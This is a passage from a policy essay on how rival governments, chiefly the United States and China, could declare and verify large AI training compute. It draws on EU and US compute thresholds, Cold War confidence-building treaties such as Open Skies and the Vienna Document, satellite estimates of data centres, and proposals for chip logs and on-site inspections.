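The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also give a hardware-based formula for compute: number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × the share of that speed the chips achieve. One widely used chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the figures for the run above are based on chips achieving about 40% of that speed.

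Rivals would do better to exchange the hardware version of the calculation, which reveals only how many chips ran and for how long. A competitor who saw the calculation based on parameters and tokens would learn the size of the developer's model and of its training data.

Outsiders can't easily work out these figures. Someone who knows only that a site has 100,000 chips can't tell whether a training run will take 16 days or six months, so they can't tell whether it will use 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more than ten times as much. The leading American companies haven't published the training compute of their closed 2026 frontier models, and outside researchers don't seem to have published estimates by autumn 2026 either. Some companies may not know their exact totals. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that developers don't necessarily track them.

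### Notification thresholds in Europe and the United States

Governments have used training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, and the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵.

| | European Union | 2023 US order | California |
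|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Time to reach it on the 100,000 chips above | About 3 days | About 29 days | About 29 days |
| Main duty | Notify the Commission | Report planned and current training to the Commerce Department | Publish a report when releasing a model |
| Who had to receive the compute figure | The Commission | No one outside the US government | No one |

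The hypothetical run is therefore more than five times the European threshold and just over half the American one. Only the European law still requires developers to report compute to a government, and it also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate their compute before the main training run begins. They report the estimate to two significant figures and explain their method, and the true figure should be within 30% of the estimate. If a developer reports 5.4 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be between about 3.8 × 10²⁵ and 7.0 × 10²⁵. That is precise enough to be useful to a foreign analyst whose own guesses differ by a factor of ten.

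The timing would be less useful to a rival government. A company that completed its estimate on the day training started could notify the European Commission 14 days into a 16-day run and still meet the deadline. A rival that wanted to ask questions before the run began would need several weeks' notice.

A model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to be among the most advanced. Its developer can try to show that it isn't, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute if it is just as capable. According to *Legal 500's The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

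American and Chinese companies now answer to the same regulator in Brussels. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the European Commission sent requests to companies, including Chinese ones, in late August, and in October was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. This suggests that a third party could ask companies from both countries the same questions, although these requests weren't about compute and the Commission doesn't pass what it learns to Washington or Beijing.

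### How developers can stay below a threshold

A developer can build a more capable model than its reported compute suggests, for example by splitting the work between runs, sites or companies, sometimes without meaning to evade anything. The European guidelines partly address this by counting all later training by the same developer, or on its behalf, towards the same model. They are looser when another company takes over. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For the invented run, another company could use up to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for further training without becoming responsible for the model, which is more than the EU's threshold.

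Splitting training across several data centres is also getting easier, because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own best attempts, needs less communication between chips than earlier stages of training.

Reinforcement learning also makes compute harder to count. Suppose the hypothetical model produces 10¹³ tokens of attempts and learns from only a tenth of them. Producing the attempts takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and learning from the selected tenth takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴. A developer that counted only the compute for learning would report less than a quarter of the total. The European guidelines count the compute used to generate private training data, including data that is later discarded, but they leave out tests and failed experiments.

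With distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Training a student with 5 × 10¹⁰ parameters on 3 × 10¹³ tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. The guidelines don't add the teacher's compute to the student's, even if the teacher needed six times as much. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes how a developer could keep such a teacher off the market and sell only the student. The Commission treats internal use of a model as equivalent to a release when that use is essential to a product or service for others, but a developer could dispute whether teaching another model qualifies.

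*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that no existing threshold covers inference, the running of a finished model. A model that can spend longer on a problem, or try it many times, may match one that took far more compute to train. The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that matches one trained with 10²⁶. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cautions that an older model given 100,000 times as much inference might waste most of it, but adds that developers were quickly learning to use more. It suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference.

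A foreign government may care about inference even more than training. The 100,000 chips could produce about 67 million tokens a second with the invented model if they ran at the speed used for training. Inference usually uses chips less efficiently, but even a tenth of that speed would support more than 130,000 copies, each producing 50 tokens a second. A government worried about automated hacking or research would want to know about that capacity whether or not anyone was training a new model.

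A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and how fine-tuning can change a model using less than 1% of its original compute. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and more developers exceed the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a dangerous model while producing too many reports about ordinary ones.

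Split training runs, reinforcement learning, distillation and inference all use chips, so a declaration of a developer's total chip use over a year would be harder to get around than a declaration of separate runs. It wouldn't reveal better algorithms, but those are among the secrets a developer is least likely to give up.

A declaration form has to specify which chip speed to use, because the choice can determine whether a cluster crosses a threshold. The revoked American order also covered clusters with a theoretical top speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. At the peak speed used earlier, the 100,000 chips would fall just below that threshold, at 9.9 × 10¹⁹. The same chips run about twice as fast when they calculate with shorter, less precise numbers, which would put them well above it.

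### Advance notice of troop exercises

Governments faced a similar measurement problem with military exercises. A large exercise can hide preparations for an attack, as Warsaw Pact manoeuvres did before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Under the Helsinki, Stockholm and Vienna agreements, states gave advance notice of exercises above a certain size, and that threshold fell over time.

| Agreement | Troops that required notice | Notice | Outside observation |
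|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | More than 25,000 | 21 days | Voluntary invitations |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | 13,000 | 42 days | Required from 17,000 troops, plus inspections that a state couldn't refuse outright |
| Vienna Document, from 1992 | 9,000 | 42 days | Required from 13,000 troops, plus inspections and visits |

The later agreements also counted tanks, so an army couldn't avoid giving notice by holding exercises with fewer soldiers and more vehicles. A declaration of compute could likewise use more than one measure, such as total operations and chip-days.

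Compliance with the Helsinki rules was uneven. In 1981 the Soviet Union announced a very large exercise, Zapad-81, but left out its name and the number of troops, which the Reagan administration later called a violation. States complied much better after Stockholm, when inspectors could check the notices and relations between the blocs were improving. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from inspections rather than better relations.

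After the Cold War, armies shrank and rarely held exercises large enough to require notice. Smaller forces could also do more damage than before, so the notice thresholds no longer matched the danger. Western governments proposed lowering them, but Russia resisted, and the 2011 edition of the Vienna Document is still the latest full version. An AI declaration form with a fixed threshold would probably become outdated much faster.

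Russia used two gaps in the rules. One is that states don't have to give 42 days' notice of an exercise that comes as a surprise to the troops taking part. On 26 February 2014, President Putin ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops while Russian forces were seizing Crimea. Commanders need this exemption to test whether their units are ready, but other governments couldn't tell the test from preparations for a wider war.

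The other gap concerned size. For Zapad-2017, Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops, 300 short of the number that would have required them to invite observers. Western estimates varied widely but were generally several times higher. Russia could treat simultaneous exercises as separate events under separate commands. An AI developer could similarly call one project several training runs.

In the winter of 2021–22, Russia massed more than 100,000 troops around Ukraine and described some of the movements as exercises. On 11 February 2022, Ukraine used a Vienna Document procedure that gives a state 48 hours to explain unusual military activity. Russia didn't answer and invaded on 24 February.

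The document couldn't stop a government that had decided to attack. Its one advantage was that Russia had to answer a specific question by a deadline, so its silence was evidence. That evidence had limited value as a warning, because American intelligence and commercial satellites had already shown the build-up. A rival might learn more from a missed deadline about AI, because much less AI activity is visible from above.

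### Yearly forms on biological research

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information each year on high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. In 1991 they added past weapons programmes, vaccine factories and national laws. Their declarations are due each April.

In the early 2010s, only about 40% of the parties submitted a form each year, and the share rose to a little over half in the early 2020s. Puscas found that a shortage of trained staff was part of the reason, but that unwillingness was the larger and more persistent problem. States face little penalty for missing a year because many others miss it too. If only two rivals exchanged forms, each would notice at once if the other failed to send one.

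Submitting a form doesn't prove that its contents are true. The Soviet Union took part from the start while it ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, which Russia partly admitted in 1992. There was no inspection system to check the forms, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Western governments learned about the programme mainly from defectors.

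Forms can also mislead when states fill them in honestly. States can report that nothing important has changed since last year, and Puscas notes that some may do so even when their biotechnology industry has advanced a great deal. She also records complaints that the questions may become outdated as science advances. In AI this could happen within a year, for example if a form covered only training when developers had moved most of their chips to inference.

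Language is another, simpler obstacle. The United Nations circulates the forms only in the language each state wrote them in, so many officials can't easily read them. The United States and China could avoid this by filling in a short form in both languages, with numbers and fixed choices instead of long descriptions.

### The lists exchanged by India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have a much better record of sending declarations, though they ask less of each other. In December 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to exchange lists of the sites' latitudes and longitudes every 1 January. They first exchanged lists in 1992 and have done so every year since, including after the Kargil war of 1999, the military stand-off of 2001–02 and the fighting of May 2025.

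The exchange has probably lasted because it is short, happens on a fixed date and goes through diplomats who need no new decision from their leaders. It also addresses the fear Pakistani officials had, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, that India might do the same to their enrichment plant at Kahuta. The lists are not public, so neither government has to defend their contents at home.

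Neither country can inspect the sites on the other's list. In 1992 each reportedly believed that the other had left out an enrichment plant. The exchange continued, perhaps because the lists had a limited purpose. The agreement didn't clearly protect a site left off the list, so each state had some reason to list everything.

The lists don't cover the number of warheads or what happens inside a building, and both countries have continued to enlarge their arsenals. There is also no good evidence that the agreement prevented an attack. But its record shows that rivals can keep up a small declaration through severe crises.

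Two governments could exchange lists of their largest AI data centres and pledge not to attack or sabotage each other's, including through computer networks. The lists would reveal little, since such large sites are hard to hide. But a government that suspected its rival of training a dangerous model might want to keep the option of sabotage, and either might leave a military site off its list.

### Adapting the Vienna Document to military AI

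In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nicolò Miotto proposes reusing parts of the exercise rules. He works at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 member states include the United States and Russia but not China. He thinks states are unlikely to amend the Vienna Document soon because of Russia's war against Ukraine, so he recommends voluntary measures inside the OSCE and similar ones elsewhere.

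Miotto chooses the least intrusive chapters. Under the existing rules on defence planning, states exchange information on their forces, doctrine, budgets and major equipment purchases for the coming years. He would add spending on military AI, the weapons that use it and any new doctrine for its use. Any state could ask for clarification, and senior officers could discuss the answers at an existing seminar on military doctrine. He would also apply the rules on dangerous military incidents to accidents involving AI.

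Another chapter requires a state that deploys a new type of major weapon to demonstrate it to the other states. Miotto suggests doing this for weapons that use AI. An army could show how an armoured vehicle plans its own route but keep the software and training data secret.

Miotto makes a reasonable case that governments would accept this. They are unlikely to let rivals inspect military software, and experts don't yet have dependable ways to test it. OSCE states adopted 16 voluntary cybersecurity measures between 2013 and 2016, including exchanges of doctrine and strategy. However, he doesn't show how fully states carried them out, which is harder than agreeing to them.

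The proposal would reveal more about what a state has deployed than about what it is developing. Miotto limits it to narrow AI, meaning programs for particular tasks, in the tanks, aircraft and other conventional weapons that the Vienna Document covers, and leaves out warships and nuclear command systems. It would mostly exclude frontier models, which can do many kinds of work and often belong to companies.

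Software also fits poorly into rules about new types of equipment. An army can change a drone's behaviour overnight without changing anything a visitor could see, and a demonstration shows only the behaviour its host has chosen. The Vienna Document reassured states most when it combined numbers with inspection, and Miotto largely sets inspection aside. His measures could still help a government interpret a neighbour's new weapons, but neither Washington nor Beijing could use them to find out how close the other was to a more powerful model.

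His most transferable suggestion is probably the procedure for asking questions about planning information. Developers plan large purchases of chips and power years ahead, much as armies plan purchases of tanks. A government could declare how much it expects its largest clusters to grow over the next two years and answer questions about that growth without describing any model.

### A minimal form for two rivals

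The form at the start of this section would be too detailed for a first exchange. It includes sites and chip counts, which China in particular may want to hide while the United States restricts its access to chips. In a first version, countries could describe their largest AI projects without identifying them.

The form would cover any project that will use more than 10²⁶ FLOP within 12 months. The total would include all stages of training, the generation of training data and any teacher model, across all sites and related companies. Two runs the size of the invented one would together use 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the threshold. The entries below are also invented.

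| Line | Example |
|---|---|
| Period covered | January to June 2027 |
| Number of projects above the threshold | 3 |
| Size of the largest: 1–3, 3–10, 10–30 or over 30 times the threshold | 3–10 |
| Month when the largest starts | March |
| Who runs each project: a company, a civilian agency or the military | Company, company, civilian agency |
| Dangers that developers will test for, and who will do the tests | Cyberattack and biological weapons; the company and a national institute |
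| Largest block of computing power set aside for inference, in the same kind of bands | Second band |
| Corrections to the last form | One project began two months late |

The two governments would exchange forms in English and Chinese every 1 January and 1 July, even if they had no projects to report. They would give 42 days' notice of any large project that wasn't on the last form, which is longer than the 29 days or so the hypothetical cluster needs to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The other side could ask about the project before work began, and would get an answer within ten days. The governments would review the threshold every year and promise not to use the forms to plan attacks or sabotage.

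The wide bands would protect most commercial secrets, since a competitor can't work out a model's size or design from them. A rival who believed the form could still rule out a secret project 100 times larger than anything known. Beijing might want wider bands or something in return.

The line for corrections is there because plans change and officials make mistakes. If a government can report an error without embarrassment, its rival is less likely to treat every mismatch as deception. The line on who runs a project is easier to falsify, because a company can do military work, but a false answer might cause trouble if it were discovered.

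A first form would raise trust only slightly. In the earlier examples, trust starts at 30%. If 95% of trustworthy rivals and 80% of untrustworthy ones would send a plausible form, receiving one raises trust to only about 34%. Later forms become more informative if an analyst can compare the earlier ones with models released since then, chip purchases and the government's own intelligence.

The form does not guard against the two kinds of cheating that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies: large undeclared projects on known computers, and whole clusters that a state has hidden. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also treats finding the computers and checking what they do as separate problems. Satellites, visits and devices attached to the chips might each solve part of these problems.

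Washington would also have to collect the information before declaring it. No general federal rule has required American developers to report their large training runs since the 2023 order was revoked, and California's law doesn't fill the gap. Companies could volunteer their figures to the government. If one of the largest refused, the government would have to leave that company's projects off the form or guess the figures, and Beijing might read an omission as concealment.

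## Letting a rival check: Open Skies and the inspection of data centres

A declaration is more useful if the rival who receives it can check whether it is true. States can make some checks without permission, using satellites and other instruments of their own, known as national technical means. A very large data centre, for example, is hard to hide from a satellite. Other checks, such as counting the chips inside the building, require the host to let inspectors in. The Treaty on Open Skies is a precedent for governments agreeing to be observed by rivals. It allowed former Cold War enemies to photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft.

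### Eisenhower's offer and the U-2 flights

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military blueprints and photograph each other's territory from the air without limit. He wanted to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament and to reduce the secrecy around the Soviet armed forces, according to *Open Skies*, a study of the proposal and its later revival.

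Nikita Khrushchev turned Eisenhower down the same day at the conference buffet. The American diplomat Charles Bohlen's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) describes the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would only confirm the fragmentary information each side's intelligence services already had, and would leave armaments as they were. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that during the war he would have given a great many roubles for good photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both countries against surprise attack.

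Both sides had a point, because a photograph of an airfield can reassure a government that fears an attack but can also help a government plan one. The proposed exchange was also less equal than it sounded, because foreigners could already learn a great deal about American bases from maps and newspapers, while secrecy protected much of the Soviet military. In October Washington offered to include American bases in other countries, but Moscow still refused.

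The United States then photographed the Soviet Union without its consent. An American U-2 spy plane first flew over Moscow and Leningrad on 4 July 1956, and the flights continued on and off for nearly four years. Soviet radar detected them, but Moscow had little reason to complain publicly while it couldn't shoot the planes down. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile hit one. The pilot, Francis Gary Powers, survived, which discredited the American cover story about a weather flight. Eisenhower said such flights were necessary as long as there was no open skies agreement, according to the State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*. He refused to apologise, and the Soviet delegation left a summit in Paris just before it was due to begin.

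American planes photographed the Soviet Union even though Khrushchev had refused Open Skies. His refusal left him with no say over their routes and no Soviet photographs of the United States in return. U-2 photographs had helped persuade Eisenhower that the Soviet Union had fewer bombers than his air force feared, but he couldn't publish them without admitting to the flights. Evidence from spying can therefore reassure a president without reassuring the public or Congress.

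### How a treaty flight worked

President George H.W. Bush revived the Open Skies idea in 1989, as the Cold War was ending. NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed the treaty on 24 March 1992, and it took effect on 1 January 2002. Its members opened all their territory to observation from the air, whereas inspectors under the Stockholm and Vienna agreements visited particular areas on the ground.

Each member had to accept a certain number of flights a year, based roughly on its size. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and two for Portugal, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. No member could carry out more flights than it had to accept, or use more than half of another member's quota. Countries didn't have to fly their full allowance, and in 2009 the United States flew 13 missions, 12 of them over Russia.

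A flight followed a fixed timetable:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| At least 72 hours before arrival | The observing state gave notice |
| Within 24 hours of the notice | The host replied and said whose aircraft the observers would use |
| At least 24 hours before take-off | The observers handed over their flight plan |
| In the next 4 hours | The host reviewed the plan and could request changes only for safety or logistics |
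| Within 8 hours of receiving the plan | The two sides agreed on any changes, or the flight could be cancelled |
| Within 96 hours of arrival | The observers completed the mission |

The aircraft could carry cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and radar. Photographs could show details about 30 centimetres across, which was enough to identify artillery or a fighter aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty*, the sensors had to use off-the-shelf technology available to every member. Each aircraft also needed a certificate that its equipment stayed within the limits. Officials from the host country flew with the observers. Afterwards the host received a copy of everything the observers had recorded, and the other members received a report and could buy the images.

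The Congressional Research Service (2019) noted that three days' notice of an Open Skies flight gave the host time to suspend a sensitive exercise. An army could also use that time to put a new missile under a roof, though not to hide several divisions. The notice therefore made the flights poor at catching small secrets, but it probably made them easier for armies to accept.

### Disputes, withdrawals and the case against the flights

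Members flew more than 1,500 missions between 2002 and 2019. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, they flew over Ukraine and Russian territory near the Ukrainian border. The United States flew over Ukraine again in December 2018, after Russian forces had captured three Ukrainian naval vessels, partly as a public show of support. The photographs gave European governments evidence they could discuss without revealing secret sources, though there is no sign the flights changed Russia's plans.

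Two disputes weakened the treaty. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres, saying that an earlier flight had disrupted air traffic there. It also barred flights within ten kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that it recognises as independent states. The treaty did forbid flights that close to a non-member's border, but almost no other government accepted that the two regions were independent of Georgia, which was a member. The United States called both restrictions violations and limited Russian flights over Hawaii. Georgia refused to accept Russian flights, and that dispute kept the members from agreeing on quotas for 2018, so regular flights stopped for the year.

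The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, citing Russian violations. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they wouldn't pass photographs of its territory to Washington. It found their answers inadequate and left in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine.

American critics also argued that satellites had made the flights redundant, which was largely true for the United States. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that commercial satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimetres were already sharper than the treaty allowed. The United States also had its own spy satellites.

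Open Skies flights were more useful to members that had no satellites. The Congressional Research Service (2016) explained that these members could share a flight or borrow another country's aircraft and sensors. They also got pictures that Moscow would have struggled to call forgeries, since Russian officials had been on board and Russia had its own copies. The Berlin research centre BITS (2019) stressed this "high degree of undisputed authenticity". Moscow could more easily dispute a satellite image released by Washington. Small countries need the flights less than they did in 1992 because they can now buy satellite images, but the country photographed has not vouched for those images.

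For the same reason, the United States and China would gain little from flying over each other's data centres. They could gain more from evidence that both accept as genuine, especially about what happens indoors.

### What satellites can see of a data centre

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so an analyst can estimate a data centre's power from the equipment that cools it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements, as described in its *Methodology*. Its analysts look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. If the image is sharp enough, they count the fans. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they found seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated the cooling capacity at 210.5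 megawatts. A permit listed how much cooling water the towers could handle, and that figure gives almost exactly the same capacity.

A second set of formulas leads from power to computing. OpenAI uses a site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips. The calculation below takes its power figure from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*:

1. Each of the eight buildings supplies about 103 megawatts to its computing equipment, or 824 megawatts for the site.
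2. One of the site's Nvidia chips can draw about 1,200 watts, and the equipment around it raises that by a factor of about 1.74. At roughly 2,090 watts per chip, a building can run about 50,000 chips.
3. Each chip can do the work of about 2.5 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. A building is therefore equivalent to about 125,000 H100s, and the site to about a million.

Epoch AI's total is 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. In September 2026 Oracle said that six of the buildings, with 618 megawatts in total, had gone to the customer. That is exactly 103 megawatts each, but it is weaker confirmation than it looks because Crusoe, which built the site, had already reported that figure. Epoch AI also used cooling equipment and other evidence to estimate each building's total power, including cooling. The results ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and it chose 147. Its claim that the last two buildings are running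 is only an estimate based on the pace of construction.

A foreign analyst without company statements to draw on would be less certain. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 824 megawatts, this would mean a range of roughly 590 to 1,150 megawatts.

The type of chip can matter even more. At Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, analysts used blurred fans, water vapour and parked cars to infer which buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, assuming it uses Huawei's own chips. Abilene gets about 2.6 times as much computing from each megawatt. If Horinger secretly held chips like those in Abilene, it would have about 210,000 H100-equivalents with no visible change in its rooftop fans.

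### What the pictures leave out

Satellites are best at following construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. The builder said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. In Memphis, Tennessee, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, which had permits for 15, according to the report. xAI removed the extra turbines after public complaints.

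The first building at Abilene took almost 16 months to go from land clearing to full operation. A rival watching by satellite would therefore have had more than a year's warning of a large increase in capacity, which is useful to planners who fear a sudden one.

But the pictures don't cover everything. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Many sites below 100 megawatts escape notice, and some large ones have no obvious cooling fans outside. Analysts also make mistakes. When Epoch AI misidentified the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its model estimated the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for its size. Intelligence agencies have better cameras and other sources, but a state that wanted to hide a data centre could also try harder than a company normally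 would.

A photograph of a data centre's roof does not show what the chips inside are doing. If the chips at Abilene ran at the speeds assumed for the hypothetical training run in the previous section, the site could finish that run in about a day and a half. In 90 days it could complete nearly 60 such runs or one very large one, or it could be used to answer customers' questions instead.

Electricity records can narrow this down a little. An idle site uses less power than a busy one, and large training runs produce long periods of high demand, but heavy use by customers can look similar. A foreign government can't normally read a single site's meter without the host's help, and both Abilene and the Memphis site have gas turbines whose output needn't pass through the public grid.

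### Visits and chip counts

By early December 2026, no government was known to have let a rival inspect an AI data centre. None of the seven measures from the workshop described by Shoker and colleagues involved such a visit, although the paper's historical examples included on-site monitoring.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review, divides the task into four questions:

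- Did the developer produce its declared models in the way it says?
- Do those models have the properties it claims, such as a low score on a test for weapons skills?
- Do the declared projects account for all the work done at known data centres?
- Are there any hidden data centres?

A rival that wants to cheat will look for whatever inspectors are worst at checking. Perfect records from every known data centre are of little use if the rival has built another one inside a mountain.

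A visit can be most useful for answering the third question, and it needs no new technology. Inspectors could walk an agreed route, count the racks, check the chips' serial numbers and read the power meter. If each rack holds 72 chips, a building with 50,000 chips has about 700 racks, few enough for a team to count. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends that governments first try such inspections at only the largest clusters, and suggests that unique identifiers on chips would make the work much easier.

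The three days' notice used in Open Skies would suit a chip count, because a host couldn't easily remove 50,000 chips in that time without a visible convoy of lorries. But the host could stop a forbidden training run within minutes of receiving notice. To find out what the chips did last month, inspectors need a record that the host can't alter, or they have to be on site most of the time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often replace technical methods that don't yet work. Such access also leaves the host more exposed.

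### Logs that a host can't rewrite

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed such a record in 2023. Under his scheme, a chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if the weights change but doesn't reveal them. The developer would keep detailed records of each training run. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the developer to show which declared run had produced them. They would repeat a small part of that run to check that the developer hadn't invented the records. Governments would also track chip sales, so nobody could gather many chips outside the system.

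Random sampling makes this practical even at a huge site. If a hidden run used a fraction f of the chips and inspectors check n chips, the chance that they find at least one of those involved is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the hidden run used 1% of the chips, checking 300 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that it used, whether the site has 100,000 chips or a million. Rechecking a thousandth of the hypothetical training run would take 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, which 1,000 chips could complete in only about 38 hours.

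Today's chips don't keep such a log in a form that a rival could trust. Some have security features, such as a check at start-up that only approved software is running, but the RAND paper warns of severe security problems, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust. Chinese inspectors might suspect that an American-designed chip had a hidden way to falsify its log, and Americans might suspect the same of Huawei's chips. Repeating part of a run also leaves some room for a forged record, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines.

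### Sensors and network taps

Researchers are therefore also looking for evidence outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers two kinds of external device that engineers could add to existing data centres. A network tap would copy the data passing between chips. Analog sensors would measure physical quantities such as power, so inspectors could compare the work a site must have done with what it has declared.

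Small errors matter at large sites. Suppose inspectors can account for the computing at a site like Abilene to within 5%. That margin is equivalent to about 51,000 H100s, which could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A developer could therefore hide a training run above the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP within it.

Another approach is to recognise AI training from its pattern of power use, network traffic and chip activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that programs given these readings identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody in those tests was trying to deceive the programs, and if hidden training runs are rare, most alarms could be false even at that accuracy. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 jobs at a data centre are hidden training runs and that a program is wrong about 5% of jobs of either kind. It would catch nine or ten of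 the hidden runs and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be real.

Work published in 2026 has begun to deal with deception. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* tests a detection program against operators who try to disguise their training. The program uses physical readings that Nvidia's chips already supply, so it doesn't slow them down, but a hostile host might be able to alter readings that pass through its own computers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* instead uses the electric current flowing into the chip, with recordings from an Nvidia H200 that include some of training hidden inside work declared as inference.

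Network taps are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic, so that inspectors could later compare it with the declared work. Engineers would still have to build the device, install it at full scale and convince two hostile governments that it has no back door. According to the RAND paper, hosts will probably be able to get round both chip-based and external methods until there is substantial progress on problems like these.

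Its other suggestions depend on people: interviews with staff, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. These need little or no new technology, so governments could start on them now, but nobody knows how well they would work. A secret project that uses thousands of chips for months needs many engineers, any of whom might talk. But an employee in an authoritarian state, or one with a security clearance in a democracy, risks prison by talking.

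### Tests on the host's premises

Inspectors may want to examine the model itself, for example to test whether it can help design a biological weapon. The host won't hand over the weights, and the inspectors may be just as unwilling to share their test questions, which would reveal what they fear and perhaps what they know.

A small computing cluster that both sides guard could solve this. The host would load the model, the inspectors would load the test, and only an agreed result would leave the room. Afterwards, the two sides would have to erase or destroy the cluster's memory. Nuclear specialists have designed similar information barriers for checking warheads, in which a machine measures radiation from a closed container and shows only a green or red light. In 1988, American and Soviet teams measured each other's nuclear tests, which showed that rivals could accept foreign instruments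 at very secret sites.

The host might still cheat by loading a weaker model than the one it uses. A test in a secure room proves only that the host owns a harmless model, unless inspectors can link the tested model to the one in use. The fingerprints in Shavit's scheme could help, because inspectors could compare the model on the test cluster with the one on randomly chosen chips.

### Limiting what an inspector can steal

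Each of these checks would give a spy an opportunity. The table sets out the main risks and some ways to reduce them.

| Check | What a spy might learn | How to limit it | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit and chip count | Chip types, building layout, weak points for sabotage | A fixed route, covers over other equipment, cameras supplied by the host | Possible now |
| Power meter | When the site is busy | Daily totals instead of continuous readings | Possible now, but weak evidence of purpose |
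| High-speed sensors | Perhaps details of a model's design | Analysis on site, with only a category reported | In research |
| Network tap | Potentially the model, its data and its code | A sealed device that both sides have examined and that never leaves | On paper |
| Chip logs and repeated runs | Training methods and data | Fingerprints, and repetition only on a jointly guarded cluster | Needs secure hardware and better methods |
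| Tests on the model | What the model can do, and what the inspectors fear | Only a pass or fail leaves the room | Familiar between companies and friendly testers, untried between rivals |

Open Skies limited espionage mainly by limiting camera resolution to 30 centimetres. For a power sensor, the equivalent is a limit on how often it takes a reading. The H200 recordings contain about ten million readings a second, compared with one a month on an ordinary electricity bill. More frequent readings make hidden training easier to recognise, but they probably also reveal more about how a model works. Two governments could start with hourly readings and allow more frequent ones only after specialists from both had studied what those would reveal.

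Other treaty rules would carry over almost unchanged. Both sides could use identical instruments made from parts that anyone can buy, and let each other's engineers take them apart beforehand. The host could keep a copy of every reading, which would protect it against invented accusations and make a real discrepancy harder to dismiss.

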